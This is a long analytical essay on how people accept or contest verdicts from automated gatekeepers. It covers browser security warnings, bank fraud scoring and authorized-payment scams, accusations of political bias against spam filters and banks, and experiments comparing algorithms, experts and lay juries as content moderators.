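Certificate warnings concern the connection to a site. When a browser connects over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, it checks a certificate that identifies the server. If the check fails, the browser usually can't tell whether an attacker is intercepting the connection, the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate, or a hotel's Wi-Fi network is redirecting the user to its login page.

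False alarms probably explain why people ignored certificate warnings so much more often than Safe Browsing warnings. Akhawe and Felt considered Safe Browsing's false positive rate negligible. By contrast, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, found that causes other than attacks trigger hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month. Someone who has clicked through ten certificate warnings without harm has good reason to expect another false alarm, so ignoring the eleventh is reasonable, even if it turns out to signal a real attack.

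*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) links this to the false alarm effect, a 1980s theory that each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next one. It cites a brain-imaging study in which participants processed a security message less after seeing it just once. Half of the Chrome users who clicked through certificate warnings did so within 1.7 seconds, which leaves little time for reading.

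But false alarms can't explain why Chrome users ignored these warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Part of the gap comes from how often each browser repeated the warning. Firefox could permanently save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again each time. Suppose a person leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite it. The same choices would count as one override out of two warnings in Firefox, or 50 percent, and nine out of ten in Chrome, or 90 percent.

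The design of a warning also affects whether people heed it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in plain language, made the button for leaving bright blue, and reduced the option to continue to a gray link. After Chrome adopted the new version, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent. Yet in surveys the new wording hardly improved people's understanding of the threat, so there is little sign that the redesign gave them better reasons to comply. An operator that reported only the 62 percent could easily mistake the effect of the design for trust.

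Weinberger and Felt tested a different remedy, in which Chrome stopped repeating a warning for a set period after someone overrode it. Their experiment covered 1.6 million warnings and varied the period from a single browsing session to three months. People heeded between 56 and 70 percent of the warnings, depending on the period. A longer period leaves people exposed for longer if they wrongly dismiss a warning about a real attack, and Chrome's developers chose one week.

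Accuracy may matter more than any of this. A literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment by Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues on a phishing warning system based on other users' reports. They varied the number and source of the reports, the system's accuracy, and whether it disclosed that accuracy. Accuracy had the largest influence, and more accurate warnings led people to comply more, make fewer mistakes and feel less anxious.

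Still, false alarms don't explain every ignored warning. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their decisions just after they saw a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as growing used to warnings, dominated.

Google now seems to treat people's patience with warnings as limited. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before opening any public site that lacks HTTPS. To limit the annoyance, Chrome would not keep warning people about sites they visit regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

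### How a bank scores a payment

Banks face the same trade-off with less time to decide. When someone pays by card, the bank's software compares the payment with the customer's past behavior and known patterns of fraud. It may consider the amount, the shop, the country, the device and how many payments have been made with the card in the past hour. A model trained on earlier payments uses these details to score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank lets low-scoring payments through and blocks the highest-scoring ones. For those in between, it may ask the customer to confirm the payment in an app or enter a code.

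The bank chooses the cutoffs for the model's scores. A lower cutoff stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers' payments, so the choice depends on how the bank weighs its own losses against its customers' inconvenience.

Because fraud is rare, even a good detector stops more honest people than fraudsters. In an invented example, a bank handles a million payments, and one in a thousand is fraudulent. The detector catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the honest payments.

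| | Payments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

If the bank blocks everything the detector flags, the share of blocked payments that were honest is

9,990 / (900 + 9,990) = 92 percent

The detector correctly allows 99 percent of honest payments, yet more than nine out of ten payments it blocks are honest. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would still leave 999 honest payments among 1,899 blocked ones, or 53 percent. To get that share down to 10 percent, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent.

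Asking customers first is an easier way to reduce the share of honest payments among those blocked. Suppose the bank asks about all 10,890 flagged payments instead of blocking them immediately, and that 95 percent of honest customers pass the check but only 10 percent of fraudsters do. The bank then blocks about 500 honest payments and 810 fraudulent ones, so the honest share falls from 92 to 38 percent. However, 90 more fraudulent payments get through, and nearly 10,000 honest customers have to answer a question.

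### Wrongly declined payments

Published estimates suggest the invented example is plausible. In a 2018 paper on false positives in fraud prediction, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues cited industry estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the past year. Their model used 237 features to describe each payment, many based on the card's history. In a test on 1.85 million payments from a large bank, it produced 54 percent fewer false positives than the bank's existing system.

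In 2015, the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research reported that 39 percent of American cardholders whose payments had been wrongly declined said they abandoned the card afterward. The figure comes from survey answers, not spending records, and card companies and sellers of fraud software have an interest in the problem looking large. But abandoning a card is easier than leaving most other gatekeepers, since many people carry a second card.

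People can also recognize a wrongly blocked payment more easily than a false malware warning. A customer whose card is wrongly declined at a supermarket checkout knows at once that the bank has made a mistake, and may be embarrassed in front of other people, whereas a web user who turns back from a malware warning rarely finds out whether the site was dangerous.

Wrongly blocked payments are unusually easy to repair when the question is whether the cardholder made the payment. The cardholder can confirm it with one tap on a phone, and the payment can go through on the second attempt. The browser studies didn't involve purchases, but they suggest two further steps. The system should remember the answer, so that the customer doesn't have to confirm the same purchase every month, and it should become more accurate, because an apology helps less each time the customer hears it. The job seekers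 studied by Wang and colleagues valued human review even when errors were rare, so a customer who can't resolve the problem in an app may also want to reach a person.

### Scam victims who insist on paying

Asking customers to confirm a payment fails when they are being deceived, because they do want to make it. In an authorized payment scam, victims send the money themselves, believing that it is going to an investment, a romantic partner or a safe account. British victims lost about £450 million this way in 2024, according to the industry body UK Finance.

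In 2018, Fiona Philipp transferred £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after scammers convinced her and her husband that they were protecting their savings and helping the authorities investigate a fraud. Someone who believes such a story may distrust a bank clerk who questions the payment. Philipp later sued her bank, Barclays, for carrying out her instructions. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a bank generally has no duty to refuse a payment that its customer has clearly authorized.

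In the phishing study, warnings kept many people from clicking but did little for those who clicked anyway. When staff had seen no warning, 76 percent of clicks led to the dangerous action the email was designed to produce. When staff clicked despite a warning, the figure was still 70 percent for the short version and 69 percent for the detailed one. Scam victims who are already about to pay probably resemble the staff who clicked despite a warning, and a scammer on the phone can coach them on what to tell the bank.

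Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that Chrome lets people override malware warnings partly because a determined user might otherwise switch off Safe Browsing or open the site in another browser. A bank customer can similarly try another bank, although moving a large sum takes longer than opening a second browser.

Since October 2024, British law has let a bank hold a transfer for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Before that, the bank generally had to complete or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and why it is happening. A delay restricts the customer less than a refusal does, and it can reduce the urgency that many scams depend on. It may still do serious harm to an honest customer, for example by making them miss the completion date on a house.

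Banks also have money at stake. Rules that took effect in the same month require them to reimburse most victims of scams involving transfers within the UK, up to £85,000. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent and not vulnerable, and ignoring a specific warning may count as gross negligence. A customer could reasonably wonder whether a warning is meant to protect their savings or the bank's position in a later dispute.

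Scam victims are the clearest exception to the idea that people accept security verdicts because they share the gatekeeper's goal. The victim and the bank both want to keep the money from a criminal, but they disagree about who the criminal is. A customer whom the bank saves from a scam may be grateful a month later. That gratitude would show that the customer now agrees with the outcome, but not that they recognized the bank's right to intervene at the time.

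### Filters that nobody notices

All the evidence so far comes from cases where people could see the gatekeeper act, which are a small part of its work. In the invented bank example, 989,110 of the million payments go through without the customer learning that a model scored them. Most people probably know that banks look for fraud, but that doesn't tell them which factors the model uses or where the bank set the cutoff.

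Browsers also block some content without asking. In 2013, if an otherwise normal page loaded something from a listed site, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the harmful part and showed the rest. Firefox users therefore had no warning to override or resent. Akhawe and Felt thought this might help explain why Chrome's malware figures varied so much more. Chrome later moved in the same direction. In *Intent to implement*, a 2016 message to Chromium developers, Engedy noted that many users were proceeding past warnings about deceptive embedded content. Chrome would still show the warning, but it would start filtering some of that content from the page when users proceeded.

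Silent blocking can be better for users because it spares them a decision they have little basis for making. But if 20 percent of people override a warning and the operator replaces it with a block that nobody sees, complaints may fall almost to zero without anyone becoming more willing to accept the verdict.

Even people who encounter a filter regularly may know little about its rules. When Weinberger and Felt surveyed people about how long browsers remember an override, respondents generally had no strong views and didn't know the answer. Weinberger and Felt concluded that changing the policy wouldn't unpleasantly surprise anyone. That conclusion is sensible for a designer, but people wouldn't be surprised because they had no expectations, so their lack of surprise can't count as consent.

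Deliberate choices are more informative. By October 2025, more than a billion users had opted in to Chrome's Enhanced Protection, which sends Google more data in return for stronger checks. Some of them no doubt clicked "yes" just to get rid of a prompt, but they still had to choose it. Standard protection is on by default, so the number of people who leave it on is much weaker evidence of what they accept.

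Unawareness can't be the whole explanation, because people obeyed most of the malware warnings they saw, even though they could easily have gone ahead. But it probably explains much of why so few people complain about these filters, especially among those who are blocked rather than protected. A visitor who turns back from a wrongly listed shop loses a few seconds and forgets about it. The shop's owner loses the sale and may not know why until customers start to ask. Most of the people who complain or sue are in the owner's position.

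## When spam, security and bank filters are accused of bias

The owner of a wrongly blocked shop usually complains alone, but when a filter blocks a political party, a software company or a famous politician, the complaint can reach a court or a president. Spam filters, anti-malware programs and bank checks have all drawn complaints of this kind in the past decade. The complainants say the operator rules against them because of who they are, and they rarely object to filtering itself.

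### How a spam filter learns from its users

Roughly half of all email is spam. Google (2022) replied to a complaint about Gmail by listing some of the signals its spam filter uses: the address of the sending server, the sender's domain, whether the sender has proved its identity, and what users do with the mail. If a user moves a message to the spam folder, Gmail generally sends later mail from that sender to that user's spam folder. The filter also uses these reports to judge mail to other people.

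In a hypothetical example, two campaigns each email a million Gmail users. One writes only to people who signed up, and 1,000 of them report the message as spam. The other uses a list of addresses it bought, and 10,000 people report its message. A filter with no information about either campaign's party will treat the second campaign's next email more harshly. Some of that campaign's supporters will then miss an email they wanted because other recipients complained about an earlier one.

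Other evidence comes from spamtraps, unused addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. The security journalist Krebs (2025) explains that a sender who keeps emailing them is likely to end up on the blocklists that anti-spam organizations share.

### Campaign email in the 2020 election

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University measured how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign emails from the two main American parties. They opened 102 accounts, 34 with each service, and signed them up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. The researchers left 22 accounts per service untouched and used the other 12 to test how the filters respond to users.

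In the untouched Gmail accounts, 67.6 percent of Republican emails went to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook, by contrast, sent 95.8 percent of Democratic emails and 75.4 percent of Republican ones to spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails. If an uneven result proved that an operator favored a party, these figures would mean that Microsoft and Yahoo favored Republicans.

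Reading the emails made almost no difference to how the filters treated later ones, but moving them between folders did change this, at least in Gmail. The table shows the percentage of emails that Gmail sent to spam.

| What the researchers did | Democratic emails | Republican emails |
|---|---|---|
| Left the account untouched | 8.2 | 67.6 |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2 | 83.9 |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0 | 5.3 |

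Gmail users who kept moving campaign emails out of spam could shrink the gap between the parties' spam rates in their own accounts from about 59 points to 5. In Outlook, doing the same lowered the spam rate by only 5 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. But this requires opening the spam folder, which Iqbal and colleagues note people seldom do.

To test whether differences between the emails explained the gap, the researchers paired Republican and Democratic emails that were alike in length, readability, number of links and similar features. They also paired emails that used similar words on the same topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, and the researchers concluded that a sender's political affiliation appears to play some role.

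That conclusion is too strong, because the pairs matched on content but not on the sender's reputation. A filter can treat two nearly identical emails differently if recipients have often reported only one of the senders, and the researchers could not observe those reports. They acknowledge that the filters may have learned the difference from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. Gmail also sent a larger share of each party's mail to spam in weeks when that party sent more mail, which suggests that senders' behavior mattered. The researchers had no reason to believe that the email services created the differences deliberately.

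### The Republican case against Gmail

In April 2022, the Republican National Committee and two other party committees filed a complaint citing the study with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They argued that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate gift to Democratic candidates. The commissioners voted 6–0 in January 2023 to dismiss the complaint, according to the FEC's case record, *MUR #7991*.

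A service counts as an illegal gift only if its purpose is to influence an election. In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), the commissioners accepted Google's explanation that it filters spam for a commercial purpose, to improve Gmail for its users. MediaPost's *FEC Throws Out Republicans' Complaint Over Gmail Spam Filter* quotes them as adding that even a proven difference in how the filter affected the parties would not decide the case. The commissioners left open whether the filter's errors affected the parties equally.

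The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging more specifically that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, recounts further claims that the diversions stopped once the party sued, although it was sending even more email, and that Google's own data showed spam reports about the party were within the suggested limits. If true, these claims would be better evidence than the 2020 study, because they address the innocent explanation that too many recipients had complained. Goldman, a critic of the lawsuit, thinks the evidence of partisan bias has never been credible.

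Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case before trial and called the allegation of bad faith "pure speculation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) rests largely on whom a spam filter serves. Google filters mail as a service to Gmail users, and the RNC said it was not a Gmail user. The RNC therefore could not sue under the California laws that protect a carrier's passengers or a business's customers. The judges also feared that a duty of care toward senders would discourage useful filtering. This reasoning leaves blocked senders with little legal recourse, even if the filter is unfair.

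In August 2025, the dispute moved to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be illegal. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that he did not announce an investigation. According to The American Bazaar, Google replied that its filter uses objective signals, such as how often people mark an email as spam, and applies them equally to all senders.

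### One link, many senders

Ferguson had relied on press reports about WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, said it had sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to the conservative outlet Townhall, the version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the version with a link to ActBlue, the Democratic platform, reached the inbox.

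A likely reason, reported by Krebs, is that WinRed's emails hit one monitoring company's spamtraps almost four times as often as ActBlue's did in the last week of July 2025. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, told Krebs that SURBL ignores whether an email is political and penalizes senders who hit spamtraps.

Both accounts can be true. A WinRed link may count against an email because some senders who use WinRed write to people who never signed up. But the penalty then also applies to a Republican campaign that emails only its own subscribers. That campaign has good reason to feel wronged even if nobody at Google dislikes Republicans.

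Barrabi (2026) reports in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* that Google stopped using one blocklist in September 2025 because the blocklist was improperly flagging emails. He also cites an estimate by two university researchers, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, that filtering during two periods of 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first online gift, so the dollar figure seems less reliable than the donation count. The estimate covers Outlook and Yahoo as well as Gmail, and in one of the two periods the problem affected only Outlook, which makes it less likely that Google singled out the party.

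Some critics now object to the power of email companies rather than to Google's motives. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even if the filters only respond to how senders behave, a few companies hold too much unaccountable power over political communication. Evidence about spamtraps can't answer that objection, which is about who should set the rules for political email.

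Gmail filters political mail with much the same signals that it uses for advertising, but the dispute arises because two rivals compare their results and one suspects the operator of siding with the other. A retailer whose newsletter lands in spam may be equally annoyed, but it has little reason to suspect a political motive. Even an impartial rule can provoke this suspicion if one side breaks it more often, a problem that also arises with rules against misinformation.

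In August 2026, Google announced a program for verified political senders, to start on September 8. To qualify, campaigns must be registered with an election authority, pass an identity and background check, and have no more than 0.3 percent of their emails reported as spam by users over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*).

Accounts differ on what campaigns get in return. Greenwood writes that they can bypass the spam filter. Cocito (2026) writes in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, published by a company that sells campaign software, that the program neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a spokesman for a Republican committee called the program "a real chance to fix" the problem. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, complained of a "VIP lane" for campaigns and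 suspected that Google had given in to Republican pressure.

### A security company that blocked a rival

Malwarebytes and Enigma Software both sell programs that find and remove malware. In late 2016, Malwarebytes broadened its criteria for unwanted software, and its program began to quarantine Enigma's products, labeling them "malicious", a "threat" and "potentially unwanted programs". The stated reason, according to Goldman's *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, was that the products were scareware, software that frightens people into paying for protection they may not need. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes was trying to harm a competitor.

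Malwarebytes relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects companies from lawsuits over tools for blocking material they consider objectionable. A district court dismissed the case on that basis, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2019. Goldman (2021) explains in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help* that the judges reasoned that the two companies were competitors and that "anticompetitive animus" might have influenced the labels. The law did not protect blocking motivated by such animus.

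Goldman, who helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' request for a Supreme Court hearing, calls the 2019 ruling "terrible". One practical argument for his view is that some security products really are harmful, and their makers compete with every company that might block them. If a maker can get past Section 230 by alleging a bad motive, it can put the blocking company through years of litigation, even if the label was correct. If Section 230 allowed no exceptions, however, a dominant security company could disable its rivals' products and claim it was protecting users.

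In 2021 the district court dismissed the case again, this time because it considered the labels to be opinions, which cannot count as false advertising. The Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision in June 2023. As Tushnet (2023) summarizes in *The fact/opinion divide*, Enigma could sue over "malicious" and "threat", but not over "potentially unwanted program".

The labels "malicious" and "potentially unwanted" differ in whether evidence could prove them wrong. Analysts can check whether a program is malicious by testing whether it steals passwords or damages files. The judges held that calling a competitor's product malicious is "more a statement of objective fact than a non-actionable opinion", in a passage that Enigma Software Group (2023) quoted when it announced the ruling. Whether a program is potentially unwanted depends on what its users want, since one person may value frequent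 security alerts that another finds intolerable.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, according to Dunker's *False Advertising*, because he thought all three labels were subjective and security companies would now risk liability whenever a court disagreed with them about what counts as malware. His objection is weak for a program that steals passwords but stronger for scareware, the kind of software at issue here. Tests can show which alerts a program displays, but people have to decide when an exaggerated alert becomes a threat.

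The 2023 ruling allowed Enigma to try to prove that the labels were false, but did not establish that they were. In June 2024, the district court let claims for false advertising and interference with business go ahead, according to Tushnet (2024) in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*. Malwarebytes has defended its labels as a service to users. After the 2021 dismissal, its lawyer Moez Kaba said the decision upheld security companies' right to identify potentially unwanted programs and users' right to choose, The Register reported.

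Malwarebytes' customers had installed its program to judge other software, and few would object when it removed a program that stole passwords. But its verdict on Enigma's products was open to suspicion because Malwarebytes could profit from a mistake. Customers also could not easily tell which company was right, since both claimed expertise in recognizing malware. An independent laboratory could help settle whether the products were malicious, but not whether customers wanted them.

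### Closed bank accounts

A customer can often clear up a wrongly blocked payment by confirming it. Closing an account is more serious, because the bank is judging the customer and can leave them unable to receive wages or pay rent. "Debanking" covers both closures and refusals to open an account.

Banks close many accounts for reasons unrelated to politics. They must look for money laundering, and regulators have fined some of them enormous sums for failing to do so. Because a bank risks such a fine by keeping a criminal customer and usually loses only a modest income by dropping an honest one, it has a reason to close accounts on suspicion alone, for example when a shop takes in a lot of cash or a charity sends money to a war zone.

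A bank often can't explain why it closed an account, because British and American laws restrict what it may tell customers about reports of suspicious activity. An honest customer may receive a short letter and have to guess the reason, and someone with controversial views may well suspect that the bank closed the account because of them.

In June 2023, Nigel Farage, the British politician who campaigned for Brexit, announced that his bank was closing his accounts. He banked with Coutts, a private bank for wealthy customers that belongs to NatWest. Press reports said that he no longer had enough money there to qualify. Farage soon used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal file on him, which showed that a committee had discussed his public statements and considered them at odds with the bank's values.

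NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed Nigel Farage's Coutts account with a BBC journalist. NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to review the decision to close the account. The firm concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, because the account was losing money, but it also found that Coutts had considered how Farage's views might affect its reputation. Farage called the review a whitewash. NatWest apologized to him and reached a settlement in 2025.

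The file is strong evidence that politics was a factor in one closure, but not that it was the only cause. A committee of people made the decision, not a machine. Evidence that such closures are common is much weaker. In September 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported that none of the banks and payment companies it had asked said they had closed an account in the previous year primarily because of a customer's political views. However, the companies were reporting on themselves, and a case like Farage's might not count as "primarily" political.

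US President Trump signed an executive order against debanking on August 7, 2025. Cooley's *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue* (2025) notes that the term usually means dropping customers whom a bank considers risky, while the order targets "politicized or unlawful debanking". This phrase covers restrictions based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business activities that the bank disfavors for political reasons.

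The order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), states that banks have closed accounts for such reasons, but it names no affected customer. Its most specific example is about surveillance. It states that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the federal government suggested that banks flag payments containing terms such as "Trump" or "MAGA". If that is accurate, officials treated political words as a sign of risk, but the example does not show how many people lost their accounts.

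The order gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from the guidance they use to supervise banks. Federal regulators had already begun doing so, according to Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025). Reputation risk is the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad. It makes political and compliance reasons hard to separate, because a banker with no political views can still drop a customer whom other people dislike. Removing it takes away that reason for dropping customers, but a bank with a political motive could still cite the risk of financial crime.

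The order also gave regulators 120 days to look for past cases. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that nine of the largest had restricted lawful industries or given them extra scrutiny between 2020 and 2023. The industries included oil and gas, firearms and tobacco. These findings support the complaint that banks avoided controversial industries, but they are not evidence that the banks dropped individuals for their beliefs.

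In January 2026, Trump himself sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons after the Capitol attack. The bank replied that it does not close accounts for political or religious reasons, but does close those that create legal or regulatory risk. In a February 2026 court filing, it confirmed telling him in February 2021 that it would close some of his accounts. The timing fits either explanation, since the attack had made him both more controversial and more likely to face legal trouble.

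Fraud checks on payments remain widely accepted. Farage and Trump objected instead to judgments about them as customers, which their banks did not initially explain. Britain has since introduced rules that generally require banks to give 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain the decision in specific terms. The rules apply to contracts made from late April 2026 and make exceptions for suspected serious crime, so some customers whom a bank wrongly suspects may still never learn why it closed their accounts.

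## Experiments on who should decide about posts

The campaigns, software makers and bank customers who complained of bias all distrusted whoever had ruled against them. We can't tell from their complaints whether they would have accepted the same verdict from someone else. Experiments on social media posts offer better evidence, because researchers can attribute a decision to a machine, a panel of experts or a jury of users and compare the reactions.

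### Nine disputed posts and four decision-makers

Pan and colleagues collected 58 real Facebook posts that some people might consider incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. They asked 56 Facebook users whether each post should be removed, then chose nine posts that divided opinion, three of each kind.

Another 93 users saw four decisions each. The researchers told them that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users had removed a post or left it up. The researchers had actually drawn the posts and outcomes at random, and revealed this only at the end. After each decision, participants rated the five statements about legitimacy, for a total score of 5 to 25.

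The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement with the decision raised the total by about 1.9 points, so moving from full disagreement to full agreement added about 7.4. Replacing the algorithm with the expert panel added only 1.8. Someone who is neutral about an algorithm's decision would therefore rate the algorithm about as highly as an expert panel whose decision they mildly disagree with.

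Experts also scored 1.7 points higher than user juries, but the experiment found no reliable difference between algorithms and either juries or contractors. When participants disagreed with a decision, they gave the decision-maker a lower score, and the drop was similar for all of them. There was no sign that experts' higher standing reduced this drop.

Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analyzed each statement separately, so the statement about satisfaction does not by itself explain the effect of agreement. Many participants justified their ratings only by their opinion of the post and what had happened to it. Some judged how trustworthy a process was in general from the single decision they had seen, which the researchers had picked at random.

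At the end, participants compared the four directly. The table shows the percentage who named each one. Some columns add up to more than 100 because participants could name more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14 | 35 | 9 | 46 |
| Algorithm | 30 | 34 | 51 | 13 |
| Expert panel | 41 | 9 | 28 | 8 |
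| User jury | 28 | 27 | 18 | 36 |

People were split on the algorithm. About half of those who called it the most impartial said that it has no beliefs or agenda. Of those who trusted it least, half said that it lacks human understanding, and 40 percent said that it performs poorly. People also attached more conditions to their support for the algorithm than to their support for the others. For example, some supported it only if it had been built fairly or if a human could hear appeals.

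The sample was small and came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks whose workers differ from Facebook users in general. It was large enough to detect the strong effect of agreement but not to rank all four decision-makers. The researchers also chose divisive posts, so disagreement could have a larger effect than it would with, for example, advertisements for counterfeit shoes.

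### Experts, lay juries and a coin flip

Martel and colleagues told all 3,000 participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, so that agreement would not affect the comparison. Each participant rated 20 panels or other decision-makers that decided whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The panels in the table have three members who do not discuss the content, and the lay members have no special qualifications.

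| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

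The algorithm scored only 0.19 points higher than a coin flip. No decision-maker is more impartial than a coin, so people evidently want more than impartiality. The head of the company scored no higher than the coin, which fits the suspicion of operators seen throughout the disputes over spam filters and bank accounts.

Participants rated some lay juries about as highly as experts. Juries scored higher if they had 30 members rather than three, if the members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and if they discussed the content. Increasing the size to 3,000 brought no further gain. A nationally representative jury with all three features scored 4.21 and a politically balanced one 4.15, about the same as subject experts who worked separately. Experts who discussed the content scored slightly higher, at about 4.33, but when participants had to choose between two panels, they picked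 the improved lay juries about as often.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, though still above a basic lay jury. They preferred the best lay jury to the best expert panel, while Democrats preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans also rated lay juries higher when the members had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to the particular experts rather than to expertise itself. Ratings of the algorithm, the company head and the coin differed little by party. An operator that replaced fact-checkers with an algorithm might therefore narrow the gap between the parties, but mainly by losing Democrats' confidence.

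Martel and colleagues asked participants in July and August 2023 about a "computer algorithm". They did not say how accurate it was, and they marked its qualifications as "not applicable". Some participants may have pictured the software that ranks their feed, and probably few pictured a chatbot that could explain its decision and answer objections. The low rating is good evidence of how people viewed an unexplained algorithm in 2023, but weaker evidence of how they view the language models platforms use now.

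### Clear violations and ambiguous posts

An earlier experiment found no such penalty for machines. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or profanity, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a platform employee with a common local first name, such as John or Pedro, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Participants rated the two about equally for fairness, trust and legitimacy.

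Participants did not prefer a human moderator to an AI for either hate speech or profanity. The researchers had expected them to prefer a human for hate speech, because it takes more judgment to recognize. The kind of post removed mattered far more to participants than who removed it. They rated the removal of hate speech as fairer than the removal of profanity by 0.8 to 1.2 points out of seven, depending on the country.

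One reason ModerHate's results differ from those of the other studies is that it compared the machine with an employee of the platform. Pan and colleagues also found no clear difference between algorithms and paid contractors. Machines seem to do worse than independent experts, but not necessarily worse than the platform's own staff.

Another reason is that the posts were easy to judge. Gonçalves and colleagues chose them because people in a pretest readily recognized one as hateful and the other as profane, so the algorithm was plainly right. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that varied how easy a comment was to judge. Nearly 400 people thought they were testing a new site for sharing pictures of food, according to Newswise. Over two days they came across a comment that AI, other users or an unnamed moderator had dealt with.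 The comment was clearly harassment in some versions and ambiguous in others.

When the comment was clear, participants trusted all three kinds of moderator about equally. When it was ambiguous, they trusted a decision by AI less than one by other users and were less convinced that the system was accountable, but they did not consider AI less fair or objective. Pan's participants made a similar point about algorithms, that a machine can be unbiased but still unsuited to judging a subtle remark.

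Researchers at Penn State found a similar pattern in an experiment with 18 versions, using posts about suicidal thoughts and hate speech posts. People's trust in an AI moderator depended on whether it made them think of machines as accurate and objective or as unable to judge nuance.

The worry about nuance had some basis. At a Stanford conference in September 2025, Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University presented tests of whether language models can tell a hateful remark from a post that quotes it in order to condemn it. Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* that even the most recent commercial models failed in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the errors considerably, and newer models may make fewer. But most users never see how often a moderator is right, so an operator can't assume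 they will notice the improvement.

### Language models as moderators

Few experiments so far name a language model as the moderator. At the same conference, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School described experiments in which participants imagined that a platform had removed their post. They rated language models below humans as moderators, but models that explained a decision and helped users understand the platform's rules increased trust. Bernard gives no figures, so it is unclear whether language models were rated any closer to humans than the "computer algorithm" of 2023.

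These results favor having a human make the decision and a model explain it. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, proposes something similar on theoretical grounds. He wants language models to give users good explanations, supply human reviewers with context and let users take part in the process, rather than merely classify posts more accurately. Katsaros and Kim are hopeful that platforms can build the conditions for procedural justice into algorithmic moderation, provided the platforms understand what people like and dislike about algorithms.

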